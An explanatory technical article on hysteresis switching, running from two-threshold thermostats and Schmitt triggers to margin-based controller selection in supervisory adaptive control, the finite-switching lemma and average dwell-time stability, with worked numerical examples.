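# Hysteresis switching: requiring a margin before changing controllers, modes or goals

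## What is hysteresis, and what problem does it solve?

A system has hysteresis when its output depends on its past inputs as well as its present one. The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word in 1881, from a Greek term for lagging behind, to describe magnetic materials. A piece of iron, for example, keeps part of its magnetisation after the magnetising field has gone. Engineers build the same property into switches. A switch with hysteresis turns on at one value of its input and off at another, and between the two values it stays as it was.

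A system that uses hysteresis switching keeps its current controller, mode or goal until an alternative is better by a set margin. Without the margin, a system that always picks the best-looking option can switch back and forth endlessly when two options are nearly equal, because small fluctuations can change which one looks best. Control engineers have used this rule since the 1980s to choose among candidate controllers, and the same problem can arise in software agents that revise their plans as they work.

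### One threshold, then two

The simplest heater control has a single threshold. *Relay Control*, a page of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, implements it in one line of code that applies full power while the measured temperature is below the setpoint and no power otherwise. In a hypothetical room with a setpoint of 18.5°C, the temperature rises 6°C an hour while the heater runs and falls 3°C an hour while it is off. The controller reads the thermometer once a second. One second of heating raises the temperature by 1/600 of a degree, which is enough to cross the setpoint, so the heater stops. After about two seconds of cooling, the temperature is back below the setpoint and the heater starts again. The cycle takes roughly three seconds, so the heater starts about 1,200 times an hour.

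Engineers call this very fast, repeated switching around a decision boundary "chattering". It controls the temperature extremely well, keeping the room within a few thousandths of a degree of the setpoint, but it damages the relay, the motor or the valve.

A real heater takes longer than a second to affect a room, which slows this cycle, but sensor noise can bring the chattering back. If readings are off by up to 0.05°C in either direction, the room takes a minute of uninterrupted heating to warm through the range where a reading may fall on either side of the setpoint, and the heater may switch at any second of that minute.

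The solution is to use two thresholds instead of one. With a tolerance d on each side of the setpoint, the heater turns on at or below the setpoint minus d and off at or above the setpoint plus d. Between the two thresholds, it keeps its state from the previous reading. *Relay Control* gives 0.5 to 1°F as a typical value for home heating.

Take d = 0.5°C, so that the heater starts at 18°C and stops at 19°C. Warming the room through this 1°C band at 6°C an hour takes 10 minutes, and cooling back through it at 3°C an hour takes 20. The heater now starts twice an hour. In general, for a band of width w, a heating rate a and a cooling rate b, one cycle lasts

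w/a + w/b.

The cycle length is proportional to w, so halving the band to 0.5°C gives 5 minutes on and 10 minutes off, which doubles the number of cycles to four an hour. When w is zero, there is a single threshold again, and only the one-second interval between readings limits how often the heater switches. The heater runs for b/(a + b) of the time, one third here, regardless of the band. A wider band therefore reduces the number of starts but leaves fuel use about the same.

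The temperature in a real room strays a little outside the band. *TI 810-11* (1998), a US Army manual that covers heating controls, describes a unit heater with the same two thresholds, 18°C and 19°C. After the fan stops at 19°C, hot water still circulating in the coil can keep warming the room, and after the unit starts at 18°C, the temperature may dip slightly further before it recovers. According to the manual, such on-off equipment is unsuitable where the temperature has to stay within close limits.

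### Memory, and how a deadband differs

At 18.5°C, a heater can be on or off. *TI 810-11* describes a room that has warmed from 18°C and settled at 18.5°C with the fan still running, and one that has cooled from 19°C to 18.5°C with the fan stopped. The output depends on both the temperature and which threshold the room reached last, and the thermostat's hysteresis consists of that one bit of memory.

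*Relay Control* includes an exercise in which students sketch heater power as a function of temperature, with a setpoint of 50 and d = 3, and say whether a unique function exists. None does, because each temperature between 47 and 53 has two possible outputs. The graph is a loop, with temperature on the horizontal axis and heater power on the vertical. A cold room starts at the upper left, with the heater on, and moves right along the top line as it warms. At 53 the power drops to the bottom line. The room then cools, moving left along the bottom line until the power jumps back to the top at 47. The path runs clockwise around a rectangle whose width is the gap between the thresholds.

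The American instrumentation standard ANSI/ISA-S51.1, reproduced in *Tema 1 Anexo Normas de Terminologia* (2016), defines this arrangement as "differential gap" control. The output stays at its maximum or minimum until the controlled variable crosses the gap, and it returns to its original condition only after the variable crosses the gap in the opposite direction.

A deadband is a range of input within which a device takes no action. It resembles hysteresis but needs no memory. For example, a system that heats below 18°C and cools above 24°C is idle at 21°C whatever happened earlier, because its output depends only on the current temperature. A thermostat with hysteresis has no such idle zone, since inside its band the heater is either fully on or fully off, depending on its earlier state.

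Engineers use the terms "deadzone", "dead band" and "hysteresis" loosely. *Relay Control* treats "deadzone" and "hysteresis" as synonyms. Don, in *AutoQuiz*, a quiz column of the International Society of Automation, defines an instrument's dead band as the range through which the input may vary "upon reversal of direction" without an observable change in output, and adds that rising and falling signals have separate input-output relationships. Such an instrument does have memory, since its output depends on which way the input was moving. The test for memory is whether the present input alone determines the output.

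### The Schmitt trigger

The same problem occurs in electronics on a scale of microseconds. A comparator is a circuit that shows which of two voltages is higher, for instance whether the signal from a temperature sensor has passed a danger level. In *Comparator with Hysteresis Reference Design*, Kay and Claycomb (2013) fed a noisy, slowly varying voltage into a comparator with one threshold at 2.5 V, and the output flipped many times near the threshold. A microcontroller reading such an output would get conflicting readings of whether the temperature is critical, and a motor or valve driven by the output would switch on and off repeatedly during a single crossing.

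Their remedy is one additional resistor, which connects the output back to the point that sets the threshold. The circuit is inverting, so its output is low when the input is above the threshold and high when it is below. While the output is high, the resistor pulls the threshold up to 2.7 V. Once the input rises past 2.7 V, the output goes low and the same resistor pulls the threshold down to 2.3 V. The input, which has only just crossed 2.7 V, is now 0.4 V above the new threshold. This is positive feedback, in which a change in the output acts back on the circuit to reinforce that change. A comparator with such feedback is called a Schmitt trigger. When Kay and Claycomb built the circuit with two different comparator chips, the thresholds were 2.32 and 2.74 V with one and 2.34 and 2.76 V with the other, a gap of 0.42 V both times, and each crossing produced a single clean transition.

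The arithmetic is simplest in a symmetric version, whose output sits at either +Vsat or −Vsat, the highest and lowest voltages the amplifier can deliver. A resistor R1 runs from the output to the amplifier's reference input, and a resistor R2 runs from there to ground. The two divide the output voltage between them, so the reference input receives the fraction R2/(R1 + R2) of it. The thresholds are therefore

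±Vsat·R2/(R1 + R2).

With Vsat = 10 V, R1 = 90 kΩ and R2 = 10 kΩ, the fraction is one tenth, so the thresholds are +1 V and −1 V, 2 V apart.

Noise smaller than the gap between the two thresholds cannot cause repeated switching. Suppose the true signal is rising slowly, and the noise on top of it spans less than 2 V from its lowest value to its highest. The output flips when signal plus noise first reaches +1 V. To flip back, the sum would have to fall by 2 V, to −1 V. The noise cannot drop that far, so the output cannot flip back while the signal keeps rising. With a single threshold, the required drop is zero, so any noise can flip the output back.

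The argument holds only if the noise has a firm limit. Kay and Claycomb point out that noise larger than the gap would cause additional transitions, and that the gap must be wide enough for the noise in the application. Many kinds of noise have no firm limit, though larger values are increasingly rare. With such noise, the gap makes repeated switching unlikely but not impossible.

The Schmitt trigger is named after Otto Schmitt, who developed it in the 1930s as a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis, where he took a doctorate in physics and zoology in 1937. According to the Bakken Museum's *Schmitt Trigger*, he got the idea from the way squid nerves carry impulses amid electrical noise, with one threshold for switching on and another for switching off, and the device was first called a "nerve computer". The museum holds his 1937 dissertation prototype, which is over six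 feet tall. He published the design in 1938 as "A Thermionic Trigger". Schwan and Geselowitz (2002), in *Otto H. Schmitt*, recall that he left the trigger and many other later inventions unpatented out of bitterness, because he believed RCA had infringed an earlier patent of his and found that a lawsuit would cost $20,000.

### From two thresholds to a margin

A thermostat switches between two states based on one number, but the same rule also applies to any choice between two options that each have a score. The option in use is called the incumbent, and the alternative is the challenger. For example, a navigation program might score routes by expected travel time, where lower is better. The driver's current route has 40 minutes to go, and another would take 37. A program with no margin changes route immediately, then changes back a minute later if the traffic estimates shift by four minutes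 in the first route's favor.

With an additive margin h, the program switches only when the challenger is better by h:

incumbent's score ≥ challenger's score + h.

If h is 5 minutes, the driver stays on the 40-minute route until the alternative takes 35 minutes or less. After a switch, the old route has to be 5 minutes faster than the new one before the program switches back. The difference between the two scores must therefore change by 10 minutes, or 2h, before the program returns to the first route. This is the same as the thermostat's band, with the difference in scores in place of the temperature and h in place of d.

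With a proportional margin, the challenger must be better by a factor 1 + h:

incumbent's score ≥ (1 + h) × challenger's score.

For h = 0.1 and a 37-minute challenger, the incumbent has to reach 40.7 minutes before the program switches. (Where high scores are good, the challenger's score must exceed the incumbent's by h, or by the factor 1 + h.)

Additive and proportional margins behave differently as the size of the scores changes. On a ten-hour drive, an additive margin of 5 minutes is under one per cent of the total, probably less than the error in the estimate, while a ten per cent margin requires a saving of about 55 minutes. On a five-minute errand, the same additive margin requires an alternative that takes no time at all, while the proportional margin requires a saving of 27 seconds. A proportional margin also stays the same when the units change, whereas an additive margin of 5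 has to become 300 when someone converts minutes to seconds. However, a proportional margin makes sense only for positive scores, and as both scores approach zero, the margin shrinks towards zero and no longer protects against chattering.

With either margin, the system can stay in the wrong state within the band. How wide to make the band depends on how much harm that does compared with switching.

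A designer can also limit switching with a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. *Relay Control* lists this, under the name "deadtime", as the other simple cure for chattering. The two cures fail in different circumstances. Suppose the heater stops at 19°C, and two minutes later someone opens a window in January and the room quickly cools to 15°C. A thermostat with a margin restarts the heater when the temperature passes 18°C. A thermostat with a single threshold and a ten-minute dwell time keeps the heater off for the remaining eight minutes, however cold the room gets. After that, a temperature a hundredth of a degree below the threshold is enough to restart it.

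In exchange, the dwell time caps the number of switches, at six an hour in this case, whatever the temperature does. A margin alone sets no cap. If someone keeps opening and closing the window, and the temperature swings across the whole band each time, the heater will switch each time. A margin ends the switching only if the scores stop swinging by more than the band, which depends on the process that generates them.

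## How does a supervisor choose among controllers, and why does its switching stop?

In adaptive control, the scores are running totals of prediction error. These totals never fall, so two of them cannot keep overtaking each other by a fixed proportion unless both grow without limit. If one candidate's total stays small, the switching must stop, and the margin determines how many switches can happen before then.

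Engineers use adaptive control when they do not know a system, called the plant, well enough to design a single controller for it. For instance, a robot arm behaves differently under different loads, and a controller tuned for a light load may make the arm oscillate under a heavy one. A designer can prepare several candidate controllers in advance, each suited to one range of the unknown quantities, such as the load. A higher-level program, the supervisor, then picks among them while the plant runs.

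A wrong pick can be worse than no control at all. Take a plant with one input u and one output y, which follows

dy/dt = y + b·u,

with time in seconds. With no input, the output grows 2.7-fold every second. The designer wants to bring it to zero and knows that b is either +1 or −1, but not which. If b is +1, the controller u = −2y gives dy/dt = −y, and the output dies away. If b is −1, the same controller gives dy/dt = 3y, and the output grows about twentyfold every second. The controller u = 2y does the reverse. Each candidate stabilises one of the two possible plants and drives the other towards infinity.

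### Trying the candidates in a fixed order

A supervisor can try controllers in turn until one works. Fu (2014), in *Switching Adaptive Control*, traces this approach to a surprising 1985 result by Bengt Mårtensson, who proved that an automatic search can stabilise a linear plant even if the designer knows almost nothing about it except how complex a controller must be for some controller of that complexity to work.

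The search can pass through many bad controllers before it finds a good one. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems via Switching Control* (1986), Fu and Barmish simulated a controller of Mårtensson's type on the plant above, with b = −1 and an initial output of 1. The output peaked at 300,000.

Fu and Barmish assumed more about the plant to avoid such excursions. They required an upper limit on its order (the number of internal variables needed to describe it) and a closed and bounded set of possible plants. A controller that stabilises one plant also stabilises all sufficiently similar ones, so under these assumptions a finite list of controllers is enough to stabilise every possible plant.

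The supervisor starts with the first controller on the list and integrates the square of the output over a sliding window of fixed length. A controller that suits the plant shrinks this integral by at least a known factor from one window to the next. The supervisor begins testing for this decrease after two windows. If the integral does not shrink by that factor, the supervisor moves to the next controller and never returns to an earlier one. A suitable controller always passes the test, so the supervisor never moves past it, and a list of f controllers allows at most f − 1 switches. The search may also end sooner, at a controller that was designed for other plants but keeps passing the test.

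The supervisor needs no margin between candidates here because it tries each controller only once. However, it has to run the real plant with every wrong controller that comes before the right one. With windows of half a second, the wrong controller in the example runs for a full second before the first test, and the output grows from 1 to 20. Three equally bad candidates in a row would take it to about 8,000. Shorter windows reduce this growth but give a good controller less time to show an improvement.

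*Control Using Logic-Based Switching* (Morse, 1995) divides a supervisor's work into scheduling (deciding when to switch) and routing (deciding what to switch to). If the supervisor tries candidate controllers in a fixed order, the routing is settled in advance. Morse considered this perhaps the most serious objection to such schemes, because one with many candidates to try can't be expected to perform well.

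### Choosing by prediction error

A supervisor can avoid most of these trials by scoring every candidate while only one controller is running. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, describe a supervisor made up of a multi-estimator, a monitoring signal generator and a switching logic.

The multi-estimator contains one model for each possible version of the plant. Each model uses the plant's actual input and output to predict the output. The designer builds the models so that the correct one's prediction error fades whatever the input is, at least when there is no noise. The supervisor can therefore assess a model without connecting the controller that goes with it.

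Prediction errors fluctuate, so a wrong model can briefly predict well. The second part therefore accumulates each model's squared error over time into a monitoring signal. A low signal means the model has fitted well for a while.

The switching logic compares the signals and connects the controller designed for the best-fitting model. The supervisor acts as if that model were true, a principle called certainty equivalence. According to Fu, the main advantage over trying controllers in a fixed order is that the supervisor usually reaches a suitable one quickly, without cycling through all the others.

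In the example, there are two models, one with c = +1 and one with c = −1 in place of the unknown b. A suitable estimator for each, with ŷ as its prediction, is

dŷ/dt = −ŷ + 2y + c·u.

Subtracting the plant's equation gives the behaviour of the error e = ŷ − y:

de/dt = −e + (c − b)·u.

For the correct model, c equals b, so the last term is zero and the error shrinks by 63 per cent every second. For the wrong model, the input keeps driving the error.

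Suppose that b is −1, the output starts at 1, both predictions start at 0 and both monitoring signals start at 0.1. Because the signals are tied, the supervisor may begin with either controller. Suppose it begins with the wrong one, u = −2y. The output starts to grow twentyfold a second. The wrong model's prediction stays at zero, which would be correct if this controller had brought the plant to rest, so the model's error is as large as the output.

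With a proportional margin of h = 0.5, the supervisor switches when the wrong model's signal reaches 1.5 times the right model's. That happens after 0.15 seconds, when the signals stand at 0.345 and 0.230 and the output has risen to 1.57. Under the new controller the output decays. The right model's signal never exceeds 0.6, while the wrong model's signal climbs to about 6.5, so the supervisor never switches back. (A comparison with the peak of 300,000 would be unfair, because Mårtensson's method does not assume that b is one of two known values.)

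Morse's informal justification for certainty equivalence is that the model with the lowest signal best approximates the plant, so the controller designed for it ought to do the best job. The best-fitting model can still be false, but a stronger argument covers that case. In the example, the wrong controller could not make the output grow without also making its own model's error grow. Control theorists call this property detectability, meaning that if the incumbent's prediction error stays small, so do all the other variables in the system. For linear plants, it holds whenever each controller stabilises its own model's estimator and the plant has no unstable behaviour that is invisible in its output. A designer can check the first condition without knowing the plant. The supervisor then only has to keep the incumbent's error small, whether or not the incumbent's model is true.

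Hespanha and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a flexible arm with an unknown load at its tip, between 0 and 0.1 kg, and a strain gauge at an unknown position 40 to 60 cm along the beam. Traditional adaptive control adjusts a controller continuously as its estimates of the unknown quantities change, which requires a model written explicitly in terms of those quantities. The equations of a bending beam do not yield a finite model of that kind. A supervisor needs only a finite grid of possible values and an ordinary controller for each region. The simulation used 18 controllers, designed by a standard method.

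### From an additive to a proportional margin

The same survey describes a conflict in the switching logic. The supervisor should choose the controller with the lowest monitoring signal to keep the active controller's error small, but too much switching can destabilise a system even when each controller is sound on its own. Without a margin, the supervisor may also chatter.

The hysteresis rule for this choice goes back to *Design issues in adaptive control* (Middleton, Goodwin and colleagues, 1988), which addressed a problem with continuous adjustment. In the example, an estimate of b that moves smoothly from +1 to −1 has to pass through 0, where the model's input has no effect and no controller can stabilise the model. The paper showed that running several estimators in parallel overcomes such problems. For instance, one estimator could cover the positive values of b and another the negative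 ones, with neither including zero. The designer then needs a rule for switching between them.

In *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control* (1992), Morse, Mayne and Goodwin re-examined the rule in a broader setting and applied it to several families of adaptive controllers. Their margin h was additive. Alhajri and Safonov restated the convergence result from that work in *Setting the Hysteresis Constant to Zero in Adaptive Switching Control* (2011). The supervisor switches only finitely many times if there are finitely many candidates, no candidate's score ever falls, at least one candidate's score stays bounded and h is positive.

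The condition that no score ever falls is awkward in practice. With persistent noise, as Morse pointed out in 1995, signals that can only grow tend to grow without limit. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, which makes old errors lose weight. If λ is the rate of forgetting, a model's monitoring signal at time t is

∫ exp(−2λ(t − s))·e(s)² ds,

with s running from 0 to t, plus whatever remains of its starting value. An error's weight halves every 0.35/λ seconds. A signal of this kind falls whenever recent errors are smaller than earlier ones, so the 1992 result no longer applies to it directly.

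João Hespanha's 1998 doctoral thesis at Yale replaced the additive margin with a proportional one, and Hespanha and Morse (1999) presented the result as "scale-independent" hysteresis switching. The supervisor starts with the candidate whose signal is lowest and switches to the candidate with the lowest signal as soon as

(1 + h) × lowest signal ≤ incumbent's signal.

As with minutes and seconds in the navigation example, multiplying all the signals by the same positive number does not change any decision, because the lowest signal stays the lowest and both sides of the inequality change by the same factor. The multiplier can even vary over time, as long as it is the same for all candidates at each instant.

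Multiplying every signal by exp(2λt) exactly cancels the forgetting. The scaled signal is

∫ exp(2λs)·e(s)² ds

plus the constant starting value, and it never falls. The supervisor works with the original signals, which do forget, and never computes the scaled ones. Because both sets lead to the same switches at the same times, anything that a mathematician proves about switching with the scaled signals also holds for the real supervisor. With an additive margin, this step fails. Multiplying the signals by exp(2λt) while keeping the decisions the same would require a margin of h·exp(2λt), which grows with time, so a result about a fixed margin would not carry over.

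In the lecture *Scale Independent Hysteresis Switching and Some of Its Applications*, Morse (1999) called scale independence the key to proving that such algorithms work despite noise and disturbances. Switching with a fixed dwell time is also scale independent, and Morse had used it in his earlier work on supervisors. He objected to it for nonlinear plants because some of them can reach infinity in a finite time. For example, an output that follows dy/dt = y² from a starting value of 1 becomes infinite after one second, when a supervisor with a two-second dwell time would still be unable to switch.

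### The finite-switching lemma

In *Bounds on the Number of Switchings with Scale-Independent Hysteresis* (2000), Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse turned the convergence result into a bound on the number of switches. The version below follows their 2003 paper, *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*.

The lemma has four assumptions:

- There are finitely many candidates, m in number, and the margin h is positive.
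- Every candidate's scaled signal is continuous, so it cannot jump.
- Every scaled signal increases over time. (The proof needs only that it never falls.)
- At time 0, every scaled signal is at least some fixed positive number.

Consider any two times t₀ and t, with t the later, during which the system's variables remain finite. Let a be the smallest scaled signal at t₀. Pick any one candidate, call it C, and let C(t) be its scaled signal at time t. The number of switches N between t₀ and t then satisfies

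N ≤ 1 + m + [m / log(1 + h)] · log(C(t)/a).

The signals' positive starting values prevent chattering because they keep the proportional margin from shrinking to zero. Immediately after a switch, the new controller has the lowest signal. The supervisor cannot switch again until that signal exceeds another by the margin, which takes time because the signals are continuous.

The proof follows the candidate that the supervisor uses most often. N switches give N − 1 complete periods of use, each running from one switch to the next. These periods are divided among m candidates, so at least one candidate, A, has at least k of them, where k is (N − 1)/m rounded up. If k is 1 or less, then N is at most 1 + m and the bound already holds.

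If k is 2 or more, consider one of A's periods. At its start, A has the lowest signal of all. At its end, the supervisor replaces A with another candidate, B, and because the signals are continuous, A's signal at that moment is exactly 1 + h times B's. B's signal has not fallen since the period began, and at that time it was at least as large as A's. Therefore

A(end) = (1 + h)·B(end) ≥ (1 + h)·B(start) ≥ (1 + h)·A(start).

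So A's signal grows by a factor of at least 1 + h during every period of use, and it never falls between periods. The supervisor can switch back to A only when A's signal is the lowest, so all the other signals must have risen too.

By the start of its k-th period, A has completed k − 1 earlier ones, so its signal is at least (1 + h)^(k − 1) times a. It is also the lowest signal at that moment, so it cannot exceed C's, which in turn cannot exceed C(t). This gives

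(1 + h)^(k − 1) · a ≤ C(t).

Taking logarithms, k − 1 is at most log(C(t)/a)/log(1 + h). Since N is at most 1 + m·k, the bound follows.

Suppose there are three candidates (m = 3) and C(t) is 50 times a. With h = 0.1, a signal grows fiftyfold after about 41.05 increases by a factor of 1.1. Multiplying by three gives about 123.1, and adding 1 + m = 4 gives 127.1, so the supervisor switches at most 127 times. The limit falls to 32 with h = 0.5 and to 20 with h = 1.

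In an unfavourable case, the signals of A and B both start at 1 and each grows only while its candidate is in use. C's signal stays at 50 throughout. With h = 0.5, the supervisor switches from A to B when A's signal reaches 1.5, back to A when B's reaches 2.25, and so on. After ten switches, A is in use with a signal of about 38, and B's signal is about 58. When A's signal reaches 75, the supervisor switches to C and stays there.

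| Margin h | Limit from the lemma | Switches in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 127 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 11 |
| 1 | 20 | 7 |

The bound is even looser for the two-model plant earlier in this section. The right model's signal rises from 0.1 to no more than 0.6, so with h = 0.5 the bound allows 11 switches, but the supervisor made only one.

The limit grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so large errors add relatively little to it. With h = 0.1, raising the ratio from 50 to 500 raises the limit from 127 to 199. The same proof works for an additive margin, except that each period adds at least h to A's signal instead of multiplying it. The limit is then 1 + m + m·(C(t) − a)/h. With a = 1, C(t) = 50 and an additive margin of 0.5, it is 298.

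Switching stops if at least one candidate's scaled signal stays below some ceiling. If C is that candidate, the right-hand side of the bound stays below a fixed number for all t, so there can be only finitely many switches. After the last switch, the incumbent's signal remains less than 1 + h times C's, so it stays bounded too. The supervisor does not need C's identity or the ceiling's value.

In a supervisor, the natural choice for C is the correct model. Without noise, its error decays exponentially, and its scaled signal stays bounded as long as forgetting is slower than this decay. In the two-model example, the error decays as exp(−t), so λ must be below 1. Hespanha and colleagues proved that if the plant is linear, has no noise or disturbances, and is matched exactly by one of the models, then switching stops in finite time and the output then converges to zero exponentially.

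The same paper extends the result to unknown quantities that range over a continuum, and so to infinitely many possible models. The designer divides the range into m subsets, each small enough for one controller to handle. The supervisor finds the lowest signal within each subset and applies the margin to these m values. The bound keeps the same form, so the number of switches depends on the number of subsets, not the number of models in them.

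A positive margin is sufficient but not always necessary for convergence. Alhajri and Safonov showed that, with a continuous range of controllers and a margin of zero, the choice still converges if scores never fall, at least one controller's score stays bounded and every controller scores worse than the best one by an amount that increases with the distance between them. Nearly tied controllers are then nearly identical, so moving between them is a small adjustment. Chattering requires candidates that are close in score but different in effect, such as u = −2y and u = 2y when the data so far give them similar scores.

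### What the lemma does not guarantee

The final controller need not be the best one. With h = 0.5, an incumbent whose signal settles at 1.4 times the lowest is never replaced. Similarly, Alhajri and Safonov point out that an additive margin limits the supervisor's accuracy to within h of the best score.

The candidate with the lowest signal may not be the best controller, because the signals measure prediction error, not control performance. A controller that works well also produces little new evidence against wrong models. In the example, the input approaches zero as the output does, so a wrong model then accumulates hardly any new error. Fu notes that feedback often suppresses the responses an engineer could use to identify the plant.

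The final controller may not stabilise the plant from every starting condition. In his 1995 analysis of fixed-order search, Morse proves that the plant's variables go to zero after the last switch, but remarks that there is no reason to assume that the last controller is a stabilising one. The variables may have reached zero along a path that this controller tolerates, and a later disturbance could push them off it. According to Alhajri and Safonov, the 1992 paper needed additional assumptions about the plant to show that its final controller was stabilising. Later work dropped those assumptions and instead required that the score reveal instability.

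The lemma also does not limit how long switching can continue, because its bound depends on a ratio of signals, not on time. In the unfavourable case with h = 0.5, the supervisor makes 11 switches whether each signal takes a second or a month to grow by half. If the current controller is unsuitable but its signal hovers at 1.49 times the lowest, just below the switching threshold of 1.5, the supervisor may keep it for a very long time.

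Behaviour before the last switch can also be poor. A second inequality in the lemma limits the total growth of the incumbents' scaled signals while they are in use to

m·[(1 + h)·C(t) − a].

This holds because no candidate's signal exceeds (1 + h)·C(t) at the end of its last period of use, and each candidate's signal started at a or above. With three candidates, a = 1 and C(t) = 50, the limit on accumulated error is 162 for h = 0.1 and 297 for h = 1. The wider margin allows far fewer switches but nearly doubles this limit. Both figures apply to prediction error and don't limit how far a particular plant's output may stray. Whether an output that rises to 1.57 does any damage depends on the machine.

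The argument that switching stops works only if some candidate's scaled signal stays bounded. Persistent noise keeps adding to the error of even the correct model, and there may be no such candidate if the plant changes or none of the models fits it.

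## What keeps the system stable when noise keeps the switching going?

With persistent noise, a supervisor may keep switching for as long as the plant runs. The finite-switching lemma still limits the number of switches in any finite period, but that is not enough for stability. A system's state can grow without bound even if it switches only once every three seconds and would settle if left in any one mode. Stability depends on the average switching rate compared with how fast the system settles between switches. The margin and the forgetting factor together limit that rate.

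### Two stable modes, one unstable system

Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give an example with two variables, x and y, and time in seconds. In mode 1,

dx/dt = −0.1x + y and dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y.

In mode 2,

dx/dt = −0.03x + y and dy/dt = −x − 0.03y.

In either mode alone, the point (x, y) spirals clockwise into the origin, where the system is at rest. The spiral is nearly circular in mode 2. In mode 1 it is a shrinking ellipse, about 1.4 times as tall as it is wide, so the point moves away from the origin for part of each turn but ends the turn closer than it began.

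Suppose the system starts at (1, 0) in mode 1. After a quarter-turn, which takes 1.11 seconds, it is at (0, −1.27). Another quarter-turn in mode 1 would reduce its distance from the origin to 0.80. Instead, the system switches to mode 2, which carries it through three-quarters of a turn in 4.71 seconds and reduces the distance only to 1.10. It is now back on the positive x-axis, 10 per cent further out than it started, and returns to mode 1. After 100 of these cycles, which take just under ten minutes, the distance is about 12,000.

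The trouble comes from the timing, because each stay in mode 1 covers the outward part of the ellipse and ends before the inward part. Noise is unlikely to cause switches at exactly these moments, but a supervisor's switching also depends on the plant's state, so a stability proof has to cover the worst case.

Slower switching prevents the growth, because each mode then runs long enough to undo any outward movement. Della Rossa and Tanwani verified that a fixed dwell time of 2.1 seconds is enough for this system. The cycle above leaves mode 1 after only 1.11 seconds.

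### Slow switching on average

A margin does not usually guarantee a fixed dwell time, since two switches can follow each other closely if the signals happen to cross the margin in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, therefore defined a weaker requirement. Switching has an average dwell time of τa if the number of switches N in every interval of length T satisfies

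N ≤ N0 + T/τa.

The constant N0, called the chatter bound, allows bursts of switching. With N0 = 5 and τa = 10 seconds, a supervisor may switch five times in one second, but no more than 11 times in any minute.

Control theorists use Lyapunov functions to find out how large τa has to be. A Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the system runs. The energy of a pendulum with friction is an example. In mode 2 above, the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², falls by about 6 per cent a second. In mode 1 that distance rises for part of each turn, but 2x² + y² falls steadily, by about 18 per cent a second.

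Let V be the Lyapunov function of whichever mode is active. Between switches, V decays at a rate of at least λ0, so that after t seconds it has shrunk by a factor of exp(−λ0·t) or more. At a switch, the state itself does not jump, but a different function now measures it, and V may rise by a factor of up to μ. After N switches in T seconds,

V(T) ≤ μ^N · exp(−λ0·T) · V(0).

Replacing N with its limit, N0 + T/τa, gives

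V(T) ≤ μ^N0 · exp((ln μ/τa − λ0)·T) · V(0).

The first factor is constant. The second goes to zero if its exponent is negative, which requires

τa > ln μ/λ0.

In other words, each switch can multiply V by μ, and the system needs ln μ/λ0 seconds of decay to recover.

In the two-mode example, the slower decay rate is λ0 = 0.06. Changing from x² + y² to 2x² + y² can double V, while changing back never raises it. A Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive constant, and multiplying x² + y² by √2 limits the increase at either change to a factor of √2. With μ = √2, the condition requires an average dwell time of more than 5.8 seconds, but the destabilising cycle averages 2.9 seconds.

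That cycle also shows that a dwell time can be safe as a fixed minimum but unsafe as an average. Its average dwell time is 2.9 seconds, although a fixed minimum of 2.1 seconds keeps the same system stable. A chatter bound of 2 is enough to permit the cycle. The two kinds of stability are interchangeable only in the sense that sufficiently slow switching of either kind is safe, though Della Rossa and Tanwani say control theorists often treat them as the same.

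The condition on τa is sufficient, and other Lyapunov functions may give a lower threshold. If all the modes share one Lyapunov function, μ is 1 and any average dwell time is enough. Della Rossa and Tanwani also proved a converse, that suitable Lyapunov functions exist if the size of the state obeys a bound like the one derived above, with a fixed penalty for each switch and exponential decay over time. *Hybrid Control of ADT Switched Linear Systems subject to Actuator Saturation* (2026) still starts from the same ln μ/λ0 condition.

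The condition does not depend on the chatter bound N0, so a larger burst of switches cannot stop the system from eventually settling, but it can first push the state further from equilibrium. With μ = √2 and N0 = 10, the bound allows V to rise to 32 times its starting value.

### From the margin to an average dwell time

This result requires every mode to be stable, but a wrong controller can make the plant unstable. Hespanha and Morse therefore apply the result to the controller and the multi-estimator together, with the incumbent's prediction error as an outside input. This combination is stable with each candidate controller, even one that is wrong for the plant. In the two-model plant with unknown b, for instance, the incumbent model's prediction follows dŷ/dt = −ŷ whichever controller is running. A wrong controller instead causes a large prediction error, and the lemma's second inequality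 limits how much of that error the incumbents can accumulate.

The number of switches follows from the lemma's first inequality. If the noise is bounded, so is the correct model's error, and forgetting keeps that model's monitoring signal below a ceiling K. The designer also adds a small constant ε to every signal. Unlike the starting values, this constant does not fade, so no signal falls below ε.

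Vu, Chatterjee and Liberzon (2005), in *ISS of Switched Systems and Applications to Switching Adaptive Control*, write the forgetting rate as λ, where an error that is t seconds old has the weight exp(−λt). (The exponent that Hespanha and Morse use is −2λt, so their λ is half as large for the same rate of forgetting.) The scaled signals, to which the lemma applies, are exp(λt) times the real ones. At time t, the correct model's scaled signal is therefore at most K·exp(λt). At the earlier time t₀, the lowest scaled signal is at least ε·exp(λt₀). The logarithm of their ratio is at most

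log(K/ε) + λ(t − t₀).

Putting this into the lemma gives

N ≤ 1 + m + m·log(K/ε)/log(1 + h) + mλ(t − t₀)/log(1 + h).

Only the last term depends on the length of the interval. The other terms make up the chatter bound N0, and the average dwell time is

τa = log(1 + h)/(mλ).

With a margin of h = 1, five candidates and λ = 0.02 per second, which halves an error's weight every 35 seconds, τa is 0.693/0.1, or about 6.9 seconds. If K is 100 times ε, the chatter bound is 39, and the supervisor can switch at most 558 times in an hour.

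| Margin h | Candidates m | Forgetting rate λ (per second) | Average dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 6.9 s |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 3.5 s |
| 1 | 5 | 0.04 | 3.5 s |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.95 s |
| 3 | 5 | 0.02 | 13.9 s |

More candidates permit more switching because each can take its own turns as incumbent. Faster forgetting also permits more, because the evidence that put the incumbent ahead fades sooner and fresh noise can then overturn its lead. Widening the margin is a comparatively weak remedy. Halving the forgetting rate λ doubles the average dwell time, but doubling it through the margin requires squaring 1 + h, which here means raising h from 1 to 3. However, slower forgetting also makes the supervisor slower to detect that the plant has changed.

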